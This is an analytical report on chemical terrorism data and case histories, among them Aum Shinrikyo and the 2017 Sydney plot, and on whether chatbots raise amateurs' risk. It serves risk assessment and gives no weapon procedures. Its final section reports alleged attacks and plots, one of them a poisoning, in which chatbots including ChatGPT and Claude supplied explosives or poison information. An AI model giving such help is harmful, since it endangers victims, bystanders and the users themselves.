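The number of events depends on how researchers treat duplicate records and linked attacks. Castro-Delgado and colleagues removed duplicates before counting, which may be why they found 30 fewer attacks than DeLuca and colleagues despite covering four more years. They do not say how many they removed. Researchers may also disagree about what counts as a duplicate, because the GTD treats simultaneous attacks in different parts of a city as separate incidents. When news reports give only a combined casualty figure for these attacks, START divides that figure among the incidents.

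But the biggest problem with using an average is that a few events dominate it. Santos and colleagues report an average of 51 injuries and seven deaths per incident. Nerve agents were involved in only 2.1% of incidents (about six), but those incidents averaged 1,622 injuries and 224 deaths. They account for around two thirds of all the injuries and deaths in the study, so the average of 51 injuries describes almost none of the other 286 incidents.

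### The low casualty figures in the 2025 study

Castro-Delgado and colleagues give a total of 44 deaths and 996 injuries over 52 years, including 7 deaths and 500 injuries in the Tokyo subway attack. Other sources give much higher figures for Tokyo. The National Academies report 12 deaths, 54 people in serious or critical condition and more than a thousand with mild symptoms, while *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* reports 5,500 injured. The counts of one thousand and 5,500 probably differ because one can count everybody who sought medical help or only those with clear signs of poisoning, but neither method gives 500.

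The low figure is most likely a mistake in the text, perhaps a lost digit, which then carried over into the total. The GTD divides casualties among linked attacks, but that does not explain the low figure, at least for injuries. The study's table lists a single nerve agent event with 5,500 injured, which is almost certainly Tokyo.

The table also contradicts the overall totals of 44 deaths and 996 injuries. For each type of chemical, it gives the largest number of deaths and injuries in any one event. These maximums alone add up to 459 deaths and 8,457 injuries, so the true totals in the data must be at least that high, and the reported totals should not be used.

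The table's "means" are also wrong. It lists a mean of 0.68 injuries for nerve agents, but one incident caused 5,500 injuries, so the mean could be that low only if there were more than 8,000 nerve agent incidents. According to the text, 68% of these incidents caused injuries, so the column probably shows the share of incidents with at least one injury.

Even allowing for these errors, the GTD studies do not seem to describe the same records. Santos and colleagues report an average of 224 deaths per nerve agent incident, while the deadliest one in the 2025 study killed 60. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so the two groups must have classified the incidents differently or used versions of the GTD with different casualty figures.

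### Most attacks kill nobody

The share of attacks that hurt anyone is more informative than the average number of casualties, because a single very large attack can distort the average. The National Academies could confirm deaths in only about 12% of the chemical uses in POICN, and injuries in about 40%. Fewer than a dozen perpetrators caused most of the casualties.

Binder's figures are higher. Of the 284 attacks and attempts, 65 caused deaths and 159 seem to have caused injuries. (The report gives the share that caused deaths as 31.3%, but 65 out of 284 is 23%.) Binder's figures may be higher partly because they include the other weapon types and some apparent injuries. In both sources, a typical attack killed nobody.

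This seems to clash with the 2025 study's finding that 78% of chemical attacks were "successful". But the GTD counts an attack as successful if it had a tangible effect, so one that damages a building and hurts nobody may count, though it would not meet the earlier definition of attacker success.

Attacks have also become less common. Castro-Delgado and colleagues counted a peak of 32 attacks in 2016 and three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. In the VNSA database, 2017 was the last year with more than ten events of any type, and every attack since 2021 has taken place in Ukraine or Russia. Most of the earlier peaks came from particular groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017.

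Popular chatbots therefore arrived when attacks were very rare, which makes any effect hard to detect. If attacks are independent and normally average four a year, about one year in 20 would still have eight or more by chance. Even if AI doubled the rate, it might take several years of data to be sure. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* was last updated on December 31, 2024, so it covers only about the first two years of widespread chatbot use.

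### Ordinary chemicals and unskilled attackers

The National Academies found that at least 90 of the roughly 200 chemical uses in the POICN database involved toxic industrial chemicals or materials. The three agents listed as purely military in their table account for 19. Attackers have mostly chosen less toxic chemicals and crude methods of using them.

The accident record of drug laboratories may apply less to attackers who buy or steal a finished industrial chemical, because they may skip production, the stage at which most of the badly hurt drug makers had their accidents. They still have to store and handle the material, so some risk remains, but it may be much lower than for someone trying to make a military agent. The databases do not show how many attackers were in each group.

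The National Academies argued that terrorists have little reason to use AI to design new toxic compounds when dangerous chemicals are already easier to get. They also doubted that language models would make chemical terrorism more effective, because the information on the web was poor. The second argument is now weak because models have improved greatly since 2024, but the first does not depend on how good the models are.

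Binder concludes that these actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, but the evidence for this is limited. START's separate database of individual perpetrators covers 541 people, but the education of 393 is unknown. Of the other 148, 105 had at least some university education. But in an earlier version of the data that the National Academies used, only 9 of the 58 people whose subject was known had studied chemistry or a closely related field.

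The two sources seem to disagree about whether education matters. The National Academies report that better-educated perpetrators were more likely to succeed and that far more people were injured when the perpetrator had been to college. Binder points to 12 individuals who each killed at least five people and together killed 203. Only one of them is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder thinks the others probably did not. Both findings could be true, because education might improve the odds without being necessary. Reporters may also look harder into an attacker's education when the attack was sophisticated, which would exaggerate the link between education and success.

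Those 12 people matter for judging what AI adds, because their attacks show that people without advanced training could kill several others before chatbots could help.

### Lone attackers are mostly in the criminal records

All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, which points to a serious gap in the terrorism data. Of the 184 people in the perpetrator database who acted alone, 136 (74%) had criminal motives, but the main VNSA event database mostly leaves such cases out. The National Academies' breakdown of ideological attacks includes only eight known individuals who actually used a chemical in three decades, though the perpetrator was unknown in another 58 cases. Eight people are far too few to estimate how often an amateur succeeds.

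To fill the gap, START built a trial database of 71 criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Individuals were responsible for 87% of them. The events caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. That is over half as many injuries as Binder counts for 35 years of ideological attacks. But START began the project after noticing that many criminal cases had caused, or could have caused, numerous casualties, so it may have found the worst ones first. Many perpetrators were also insiders who could use an employer's chemicals or facilities, so they weren't necessarily amateurs.

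This database offers the best hint about harm to bystanders. Binder notes that perpetrators did not always intend to cause large numbers of casualties, which sometimes resulted from ignorance or indifference. Some released chemicals among the public to harm an employer or a business rival. Such a person may injure dozens of people they had no particular wish to hurt, not only themselves.

Even here, the injuries are undercounted. A criminal group released a chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. Binder found no figure for how many people were injured, despite a lengthy trial.

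### What failed plots can and cannot show

Binder argues that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. A list of successes cannot show what share of attempts fail, or how. Coverage of abandoned and failed plots is the main advantage of the VNSA database over the GTD for studying partial AI help, because the relevant cases include people who get part of the way and then stop.

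But the record of failures is patchy. All 22 events that Binder links to anti-abortion extremists were attacks, compared with only two of the 22 linked to the right wing. Anti-abortion extremists can hardly have carried out every plot they started. More likely, their abandoned plots left no trace, while the police caught many right-wing plotters early. The "success" percentages in Binder's table therefore depend on how visible the failures were as well as how capable the attackers were.

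The same caution applies to the National Academies' remark that more than half of chemical plots reached the stage of use. Someone who asks a few questions, buys something, loses interest and tells nobody will not appear in any database. The true share of attempts that end in harmless failure must therefore be higher than the recorded share, but nobody knows by how much.

Another problem is that the database lists the chemical the attacker *intended* to use, even if they ended up with a different one, as Tin and colleagues explain. An amateur who aimed for a military agent and obtained something much weaker would still appear under the military agent. This is reasonable for studying motives, but it can make unskilled people look more capable than they were.

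The plotters' later behaviour is easier to interpret. Binder found 32 abandoned CBRN plots, 12 of which (37.5%) led to a plot with conventional weapons. So a harmless failure with chemicals can still end in violence. If AI help keeps someone working on a chemical attack that will never succeed, it could even reduce the danger to others by keeping them away from guns or bombs. Binder raises a similar possibility, that a government might sometimes prefer not to steer plotters away from CBRN weapons. Relying on this would be risky, because the plotter might still succeed, or poison the neighbours while trying.

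Some people never attempt a chemical attack because they are afraid of hurting themselves. The National Academies list this fear among the reasons terrorists avoid unconventional weapons, though they rate leaders' safety concerns as only a weak influence on the choice of chemicals. A chatbot's reassurance could reduce this fear without reducing the danger. None of the databases can show whether this happens, because they leave out people who were deterred.

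### Which casualties were the attackers?

The GTD codebook has separate fields for perpetrators killed and perpetrators injured, so a researcher could subtract them from the totals. Castro-Delgado and colleagues do not report either field.

The subtraction would still not give the ratio, mainly because the GTD's "out the door" rule excludes attackers who have not yet set out. The database therefore omits people who poison themselves at home during preparation, when an amateur's accidents seem most likely.

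The perpetrator fields also mix different causes. An attacker who dies might have had an accident, intended to die or been shot by a guard. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that 2% of chemical incidents involved suicide attackers and 21% used explosives, so some of the attackers' deaths may have nothing to do with chemicals. When the number of victims is missing but the number of dead attackers is known, START enters the attackers alone as the total, which a user could mistake for a count of victims.

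There is no equivalent field for bystanders, so the casualties left after subtracting the attackers could be intended victims, passers-by, relatives or ambulance crews.

The VNSA database looks more promising because it includes plots, so it could contain accidents during preparation that became public. But Binder gives casualties only for attacks, not for the 309 other events, and neither Tin and colleagues nor the National Academies separate attackers from everyone else. START's public search tool shows only some of the variables, although researchers can request the full data. One person could probably read the records of all 593 events in a few weeks and note who was injured and at what stage. This would miss accidents that nobody connected to a plot, but it would be better evidence on self-injury than any of the averages above.

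## Case histories of chemical plots and attacks

Case histories can sometimes include details that database totals leave out, such as who else was nearby when something went wrong. The most detailed is about Aum Shinrikyo, which failed for years before it killed anyone with a chemical. The record for individuals and small cells is much thinner, and a lot of it comes from plots that police broke up.

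### Aum Shinrikyo's early failures

Aum began as a yoga school in the 1980s. After a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered members to obtain a biological weapon. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a brief by Bleek published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that members released large amounts of what they hoped was a toxin that same year, including around the Japanese parliament. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. Some members accidentally exposed themselves, and one slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but none showed signs of poisoning.

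Here, failure at the production stage protected the attackers as well as the public. People can handle a product that doesn't work very carelessly without being harmed by it, but they are in danger once production at least partly succeeds and their handling is still poor.

In the summer of 1993, Aum released material that it hoped would cause anthrax from its building in Kameido, a residential part of Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* reports that the local health office received 41 complaints on June 30 about a foul smell, which was causing loss of appetite, nausea and vomiting in some people, and 118 more the next day. Aum refused to let officials inspect the building, and they found no obvious health risk beyond the nuisance.

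Both Bleek and The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* (2018) treat this release as harmless to people. Nobody is known to have caught anthrax, but if the release made neighbours vomit, it injured bystanders, though mildly.

The chemical work put Aum's own members in more danger. In late 1993 and early 1994, the group twice tried to kill the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival religious organisation. Both attempts failed at delivery, and one of them poisoned an attacker, who survived. Villagers near Aum's main compound described members in masks and laboratory coats running out of the building where the group made chemical weapons. An accident there in summer 1994 interrupted production, and the plant was out of service by the time of the Tokyo attack.

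It is unclear how many Aum members were hurt. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that Aum publicised reports of members falling ill from sarin, a nerve agent, and blamed American and Japanese aircraft. The sarin had most likely leaked from the group's own supplies. Aum also had its own doctors and nurses, so injured members may not have had to visit a public hospital and answer questions.

These accidents gave the police a chance to stop the group. In *Japan’s celebrity psychopath*, Hills reports a local farmer's claim that police took soil samples after a toxic leak and identified sarin residue four months before the subway attack, but did nothing. That is one man's account, but the Yomiuri newspaper did report the residue on its front page on January 1, 1995, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). Aum remained free and carried out the subway attack, its worst, eleven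 weeks later.

### The lethal attacks

The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Other Violent Incidents* lists the 13 cases in which Japanese courts convicted Asahara. Seven involved chemical weapons. One concerned the production plant, and the other six were attacks:

- May 1994: a lawyer who was helping Aum's victims suffered poisoning but survived.
- June 1994: an attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people and injured about 140.
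- December 2, 1994: a man who had sheltered a former follower suffered poisoning but survived.
- December 12, 1994: a man whom Asahara took for a spy died.
- January 1995: the chairman of an association of Aum's victims suffered poisoning but survived.
- March 1995: the attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800.

These attacks killed 22 people in nine months. Bleek writes that Aum's attempts to assassinate individuals with chemicals other than sarin consistently failed, but the December 12 killing contradicts this.

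The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* explains that the injury figure for Matsumoto comes from trial records and the Tokyo figure counts victims who received benefit payments. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives about 660 people injured at Matsumoto and 6,226 injury reports to the police after the Tokyo attack.

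At Matsumoto, Aum targeted three judges hearing a case against it. The Strategist reports that the judges survived, so all eight people who died count as bystanders. Calling their deaths unintended is too generous, though, because Aum released a nerve agent among people's homes.

In Tokyo, the harm spread to the people treating the victims, as it had with American drug makers. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* reviews a study in which medical staff waited six hours for confirmation that the poison was sarin. Contact with contaminated patients affected 15 staff members, and six received an antidote.

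If police had broken up Aum in April 1994, its chemical work would have seemed dangerous mainly to its own members. A year later, it had injured thousands of other people. So the fact that an attacker has so far hurt only himself is weak evidence about who will get hurt if he continues.

### Why Aum kept going

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team from the think tank Center for a New American Security that interviewed former Aum members, including some on death row. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig thought Aum benefited from its persistence despite a series of errors in its biological work. "It's striking that they kept coming back to this," he said.

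Bleek reads the history in much the same way. Repeated failure did not dissuade the group, and the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes emboldened it. He concludes that failed attacks may be a warning of later successful ones. But Bleek worked on the early stages of the CNAS research and draws heavily on its report, so the two readings rest on largely the same evidence.

Some of Aum's reasons for persisting would not apply to a person working alone. Members who had taken part in crimes found it hard to leave, and senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. A lone amateur has no subordinates to mislead him, although a chatbot that wrongly confirmed that a step had worked could have a similar effect. He also has fewer people who might talk him out of the attack.

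Police action could interrupt Aum's weapons programmes. In autumn 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The group took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not revive the biological work until 1992. The police did not know that they had interrupted this work. Danzig's team called Japanese law enforcement's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", but found that its occasional actions made the group shelve its weapons programmes several times.

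In 1995, the prospect of a raid had the opposite effect. According to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, press reports that January about Aum's possible crimes convinced Asahara that the police were about to act, and he ordered the subway attack to prevent a raid. By then the group had a working weapon, which it had lacked in 1990. This fits Bleek's advice to respond firmly to early and lesser offences, but it also shows the risk of alerting dangerous people to a police raid and then delaying it.

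### Chemical and biological work

Danzig contrasts Aum's biological and chemical work, saying that biology requires "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Bleek agrees that the case shows the importance of tacit knowledge mainly for work with living organisms. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is therefore weaker when applied to chemicals, because her main example is anthrax production.

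Aum's chemical and biological weapons programs are unusually comparable because they had the same leader and drew on the same funds. The biological releases caused no confirmed infections or poisonings, while the chemical attacks killed 22 people. However, this comparison does not separate the difficulty of each subject from the abilities of the people who worked on it. Bleek thinks Aum's struggles with biology had as much to do with bungling as with the inherent difficulty.

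Danzig's condition, "appropriately trained", rules out an amateur. Aum had top students in technical and scientific fields, including chemists. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and roughly two dozen properties in Japan, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It still had accidents in production and a failed delivery that poisoned one of its own members.

An amateur would very probably be less successful than Aum, so Aum's death toll is a poor forecast of what one person with a chatbot could do. It is harder to say whether he would also be more likely to hurt himself. He would know less, but he would probably also work on a much smaller scale and might stop much earlier.

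### Lone actors and small cells

START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* covers 458 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events from 1990 to 2011. Lone actors, who here include small cells with no links to a larger organisation, made up 14% of the perpetrators. Their events resulted in attacks 51% of the time, compared with 42% for formal organisations.

This does not necessarily mean that lone actors are more capable, because their abandoned plots are the easiest to miss. If START missed 21 abandoned lone-actor plots for every 100 lone-actor events it recorded, the true share for lone actors would also be 42%.

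Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, used the same data and found that lone actors' plots and attacks were cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of organisations. They also found that lone actors largely matched their ambitions to their capabilities. This may have limited harm both to others and to themselves, since someone who attempts only what he can manage is less likely to lose control of it. A chatbot's encouragement could lead lone actors to attempt more than they can manage.

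#### Sydney, 2017

The Sydney plot is the best-documented case of a small cell, because two men went on trial and the court released detailed evidence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Operation Silves* reconstructs the plot from that evidence. The two men, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, were brothers aged 49 and 32 who had worked in manual jobs such as spray-painting and butchery. A third brother was with Islamic State in Syria, and through him they received instructions from a controller whom Danish reporters identified as Basil Hassan, an engineering graduate.

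The controller gave Khaled roughly the kind of help that people worry a chatbot could give, sending him instructions over a messaging app and commenting on the photographs he sent back of his progress. The two never met during the plot.

The brothers had three plans. The first was to blow up an airliner with a nearly complete bomb that Islamic State had mailed to them. On July 15, 2017, they took it to Sydney airport in the luggage of another brother, Amer, who didn't know it was there. An airline employee objected to the amount of hand luggage, and Khaled took the bomb out before Amer boarded. Police later found that airport screening detected a replica every time, so the bomb might not have reached the plane anyway.

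Their second plan was to make explosives themselves. Khaled tried to follow the instructions but decided it was too difficult and dangerous. The National Academies found that terrorist leaders may give little weight to such dangers, but Khaled, who had to do the work, seems to have taken them seriously.

The third was a chemical attack on members of the public. Khaled had received instructions in May, but the bomb had taken priority. After the failure at the airport, the controller made the chemical plan the most urgent. On July 29, Khaled reported that he had carried out part of the work and was unsure whether he had done it correctly. Police, acting on a tip received three days earlier from a foreign intelligence service, arrested both brothers about an hour later. Forensic evidence confirmed that production had failed.

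There is no report of physical injury to the brothers, their families or the neighbours. Lebanon arrested Amer as a conspirator in the plot, and a court there did not acquit him until September 2019. Khaled received 40 years in prison and Mahmoud 36. IOL's *Australian court jails two brothers for Etihad plane bomb plot* quotes the judge as saying that the absence of injuries "does not make it other than extremely serious".

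The brothers got furthest when someone sent them a nearly finished weapon. They had only instructions for their other two plans, and they abandoned one and failed at the production stage of the other. The Combating Terrorism Center also considers the delivery of materials the plot's main innovation, because it reduced the need for skill. A chatbot can supply instructions and comments but cannot mail a bomb, so the case gives some support to those who doubt that information is the main obstacle.

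This is only one case, and the police cut it short. Khaled might have done better on a second or third try. He had also lied to his helper, Hassan, about what happened at the airport, so Hassan was working from false information. A chatbot has the same limitation, since it usually has only the information the user chooses to report.

#### Cologne, 2018

In June 2018, German police foiled a plot in Cologne involving ricin, a plant toxin covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the main plotter was in contact with at least two people suspected of links to Islamic State, one of whom allegedly advised him on making the toxin. Authorities in France and Italy also alleged ricin plots that year, but much less is known about them.

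The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe’s ‘Garage Extremists’* takes a more worried view of European cases like these. One man had made only a small amount of poison of limited lethality, but Jamestown stresses that he had the intent, and that available information and technology help lone actors make such weapons. A weak product limits the harm from that attempt, but the person might go on to do something more dangerous if he remains free.

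#### The Tylenol murders, 1982

An unknown person poisoned packages of the painkiller Tylenol in the United States in 1982. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a 2025 review, puts the toll at seven deaths. Nobody has been convicted. The case shows that an attack with no known organisation behind it can kill several people, but the poisoner's training and any earlier failures or injuries are unknown. Cases where the attacker succeeded and escaped can therefore be the least informative about whether skill mattered.

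### Did incompetence protect the public?

| Case | Intended victims | Attacker | Bystanders | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aum, biological releases, 1990 and 1993 | No known illness | Exposed, no known illness | Nausea and vomiting among neighbours in 1993 | Failed at production; Aum tried again |
| Aum, attempts on a rival leader, 1993–94 | Unhurt | One poisoned | None known | Failed at delivery; Aum tried again |
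| Aum, Matsumoto, 1994 | Judges survived | None known | 8 dead, about 140 injured | Attack carried out; Aum attacked again |
| Aum, Tokyo, 1995 | 13 dead, over 5,800 injured | No figure | At least 15 medical staff affected | Attack carried out; arrests followed |
| Sydney, bomb plan, 2017 | Unhurt | Unhurt | Unhurt | Failed at delivery; turned to chemicals |
| Sydney, chemical plan, 2017 | Unhurt | None reported | None reported | Failed at production; arrests within about an hour |
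| Cologne, 2018 | Unhurt | None reported | None reported | Police, before delivery |
| Tylenol, 1982 | 7 dead | Unknown | Unknown | Attack carried out; no murder conviction |

Incompetence clearly protected people in several of these attempts. Aum's biological releases could have been catastrophic if they had worked, and nobody in Sydney inhaled anything from the brothers' chemical plan. But the outcome depended on the stage at which the attackers failed. Those who failed at production ended up with something harmless, but when Aum already had a nerve agent and failed at delivery, it poisoned one of its own attackers. At Matsumoto, Aum missed its intended targets but killed eight other people.

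The protection was also temporary, because failure ended one attempt without ending the intention to hurt people. Aum went from biological weapons to chemical ones, partly because the biological ones had failed. The Khayats went from a bomb to a chemical plan within days. Plotters in START's data who abandoned CBRN weapons sometimes turned to conventional ones.

The effect of trying again can be large. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, that every failure is harmless, and that after each failure the person tries again with probability r. The chance that they eventually succeed is:

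P(eventual success) = s / (1 − r(1 − s))

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, someone who gives up after the first failure has a 5% chance overall. If the chance of trying again after each failure is 50%, the overall chance rises to about 9.5%, and at 90% it reaches about 34%. These figures are invented, and the chance of trying again would not really stay constant. It might rise as the person learns, or fall if they run out of money or become frightened.

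Arrest lowers r, since someone in prison cannot easily try again. In Sydney, the failure on July 29 would have protected the public only until the next attempt, but the arrests ended the plot. AI help could raise r without raising s, for example by suggesting another option whenever something fails. The attacker would then become more dangerous over a year without becoming more competent. Each new attempt would also risk an accident that could harm him and anyone living nearby.

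### Failures that nobody records

Aum's history probably makes failure seem to lead to success more often than it does. The authorities did not notice the releases of 1990, and the details emerged only because researchers later interviewed members arrested for successful attacks. If Aum had given up in 1992, those failures might still be unknown. Other groups and individuals may have failed similarly and then stopped, but researchers would have had no reason to interview them. Bleek's warning that failed attacks may precede successful ones is sensible advice for police who have discovered a failure, but it does not establish what share of failed attacks are followed by successful ones.

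Accidents can also be recorded as something else. The health office in Kameido logged sick neighbours as complaints about a smell. Police collected samples in 1993, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. Aum blamed its members' illness on hostile aircraft. Even after eight people died at Matsumoto, investigators first suspected a local resident who kept chemicals at home, although the attack had put his wife in a coma.

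Court records also have gaps. Prosecutors limited the number of charges against Asahara to speed up his trial, so the list of 13 cases is incomplete. The list also leaves out accidental injuries to Aum's members, which had little bearing on a murder trial.

A solitary amateur who dies at home is even easier to miss, because the death may be recorded as a suicide or a household accident unless someone finds evidence of a plan. One who survives has a strong reason to give the hospital an innocent explanation. The case histories therefore probably undercount both the people who hurt themselves while preparing a chemical attack and the attempts that failed harmlessly.

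## Attackers who used online manuals and chatbots

Khaled Khayat, the older of the Sydney brothers, had a controller who answered his messages and looked at his photographs. Before chatbots, most amateurs had only the weapons manuals that terrorist groups and their sympathisers have posted online for decades. These manuals were an early form of partial help, because they explained only part of a task, were sometimes wrong and gave readers no way to ask questions. Research on the people who used them gives some idea of what a chatbot adds.

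### What people learned from manuals

The political scientist Michael Kenney argues in *Beyond the Internet* (2010) that the internet spreads abstract technical knowledge (*techne*) well but practical skill (*mētis*) badly, so would-be attackers still needed practice or an experienced teacher. His argument is similar to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's about tacit knowledge, but it does not depend on the special difficulty of working with living organisms, because Kenney was writing about terrorists who mostly used conventional weapons.

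Kenney's *"Dumb" Yet Deadly* (2010) looks at Islamist militants in Britain and Spain and finds that many were bad at preparing an attack without getting caught, but some of them still killed people. Incompetence lowers the average attacker's chances of success, but it does not rule out a very bad outcome.

Anne Stenersen, a Norwegian terrorism researcher, concluded in *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (2008) that al-Qaeda's online material was more like a library than a training camp, and that sympathisers mostly maintained and used it on their own. In *"Bomb-Making for Beginners"* (2013), she studied an explosives course that an instructor ran on a forum linked to al-Qaeda. She thought online training could work if a dedicated instructor was available, but found few successful attacks by people who had trained only online. Nobody knows how many readers tried and gave up, so the success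 rate is unknown.

A chatbot is more like Stenersen's instructor than her library. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an interview with the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, supports this comparison. Juelich studied Nigerian fighters who already had the internet and experienced commanders, and she thinks chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. But an instructor who has done the work also knows things that nobody wrote down. Khayat had help from such an instructor, or something close to it, and still failed at production.

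A mistake in a manual is the same for every reader, so people who compare notes may eventually discover it. A chatbot can give good advice to one user and bad advice to another who asks nearly the same question, as happened with two descriptions of a brain haemorrhage in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. Chatbot users may therefore learn nothing from an earlier user's accident.

Better information also leaves other obstacles in place. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that lack of knowledge has rarely been the only one, and that groups with close ties to local people risk losing recruits, resources and legitimacy if they kill indiscriminately. Someone working alone has no such supporters to lose, so he is probably less restrained than an organisation, but he also has less money and fewer people to help him get materials.

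### How many AI-assisted cases involved chemicals

Until recently, most research on terrorists and AI concerned propaganda. The German broadcaster DW cites a December 2025 analysis that found a notable rise that year in the use of AI to plan, research and prepare attacks. Two organisations have since published counts.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* in 2026. The paper reports "at least eleven" plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, but analyses twelve. The twelfth may have come to light late or may fall outside that period. Either way, the number is small for two continents over almost two years.

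Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors terrorists' use of technology and tests AI models for such misuse, has a longer list. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, reproduces its figures of more than 30 public cases, at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The deaths occurred in cases where somebody used AI, but AI did not necessarily cause them. The two lists probably overlap, so adding them together would count some cases twice.

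Both headline figures cover every kind of weapon, so neither gives the number of chemical cases. The individual cases that researchers and reporters describe give a rough idea. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, names five from 2025 and 2026:

- bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs
- knife attacks in Pirkkala, Finland, and Tira, Israel
- a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada

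In *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, McElroy (2026) adds the deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism found that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. An alleged bomb-maker in New York and an alleged poisoner in Pakistan, both discussed below, bring the total to eight cases: four with bombs, two with knives, one with guns and one with a toxic chemical. The chemical case was a family matter, so a list of terrorist plots might well leave it out.

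The sample is far too small to conclude that AI does little for chemical attackers. Terrorists rarely use chemicals, with or without AI. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025. Stabbings (15) and bombings (11) were the most common, followed by arson and shootings, and the list has no separate entry for chemicals.

In the Global Terrorism Database, Santos and colleagues found that only 0.19% of attacks involved chemicals. At that rate, 30 cases would be expected to include about 0.06 chemical ones. If AI had made chemical attacks ten times as large a share of the total, the chance of seeing none among 30 would still be:

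(1 − 0.019)³⁰ ≈ 0.56

So even a tenfold increase would more likely than not leave no trace in a list of this size.

The growth in AI-assisted cases is also hard to interpret, because the count would rise even if chatbots made no difference to what attackers could do. As more people use chatbots in everyday life, more attackers will have used one, just as earlier attackers had used search engines.

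### Attacks and alleged plots in which someone used a chatbot

The bombings and the alleged poisoning are more useful than the knife attacks and shootings for judging the effects of partial help with chemistry. The knife attacks and shootings provide little evidence because a wrong answer from a chatbot is unlikely to injure an attacker using a knife.

In May 2025, a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that the blast killed the main suspect, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Records from an AI chat application showed he had researched explosives.

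Bartkus died in the attack, which also hurt bystanders, but CNBC does not report whether he meant to die. His death is consistent with either a suicide attack or a last-moment error, so it should not be counted as an accident caused by partial help unless investigators have evidence that he expected to survive.

The authorities also suspected another man, Daniel Park, of helping to supply large amounts of the chemicals. So Bartkus seems to have had human help getting them, whatever the chatbot contributed. The Khayats also got furthest when other people supplied physical items.

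In January 2025, a soldier who had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. GNET describes his death as suicide, so it is not evidence of a dangerous mistake by the chatbot. As a soldier, he may not have been an amateur either.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1160* summarises the charges against Michael Gann, a 55-year-old from Long Island. Prosecutors allege that he built seven bombs with the help of AI, took them to Manhattan and left five on a rooftop. He allegedly tested some devices and discarded some in public areas before police arrested him on June 5, 2025. Gann was unhurt, and no other injuries were reported.

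Gann allegedly called the process "easier than buying gun powder". If he did, the task seemed easy to him, and that perception may affect whether people attempt an attack at all. The remark does not show how much AI helped, because he might have found the same information elsewhere. Nobody was injured, but if the allegations are true, he exposed passers-by and residents to explosives for as long as the devices lay there. An outcome table would record an arrest with no casualties and would not show how close the case came to something worse.

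The Pakistan case is the only one of the eight that involves chemicals, and it remains an allegation. The Jerusalem Post's *Teenager in Pakistan arrested after allegedly using AI for poison guidance* reports that cybercrime police arrested a 17-year-old boy in September 2026. According to the police file, he had asked the chatbot Claude about toxic substances, tried to poison his father and failed. He then allegedly asked about a different poison.

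If the file is accurate, this case fits the pattern that made repeated failure so dangerous in the case histories. The first attempt injured nobody, as far as is known, and the boy went back to the chatbot to prepare for another before his arrest ended the attempts. Police also reported that he had experimented with chemicals at home because he was interested in fuel, so anyone living there might have been at risk of an accident unrelated to the alleged plot.

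The public facts are not enough to tell whether AI made the boy more dangerous. He was already interested in chemistry, and he got the materials from suppliers. He might have made the same attempt with a search engine instead. The police were still questioning him when the newspaper published its report, and a court may reach a different view of what happened.

### Chat records and arrests

The Pakistani police learned of the boy from the FBI, which gave them the email address linked to his account and information about his internet connections. Reading a printed manual leaves no such trail. AI help can therefore make an attacker both more capable and more likely to be arrested.

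This protection depends on people acting on what they see. In the Tumbler Ridge shooting, an attacker who had used ChatGPT to plan it killed eight people and injured 27 before shooting herself. Euronews (2026) cites local reports that an OpenAI employee had flagged her use of the chatbot internally before the attack, but that nobody told the authorities.

The digital trail also affects which cases become public. Police are more likely to catch people who are careless about what they type, and those people may be careless in other ways. Suppose 100 amateurs ask a chatbot for help, 50 of them careless and 50 careful, and police catch 40% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. They would arrest 20 careless people and five careful ones. Someone who studied only those arrests would conclude that 80% of AI-assisted plotters were careless, although the true figure was 50%.

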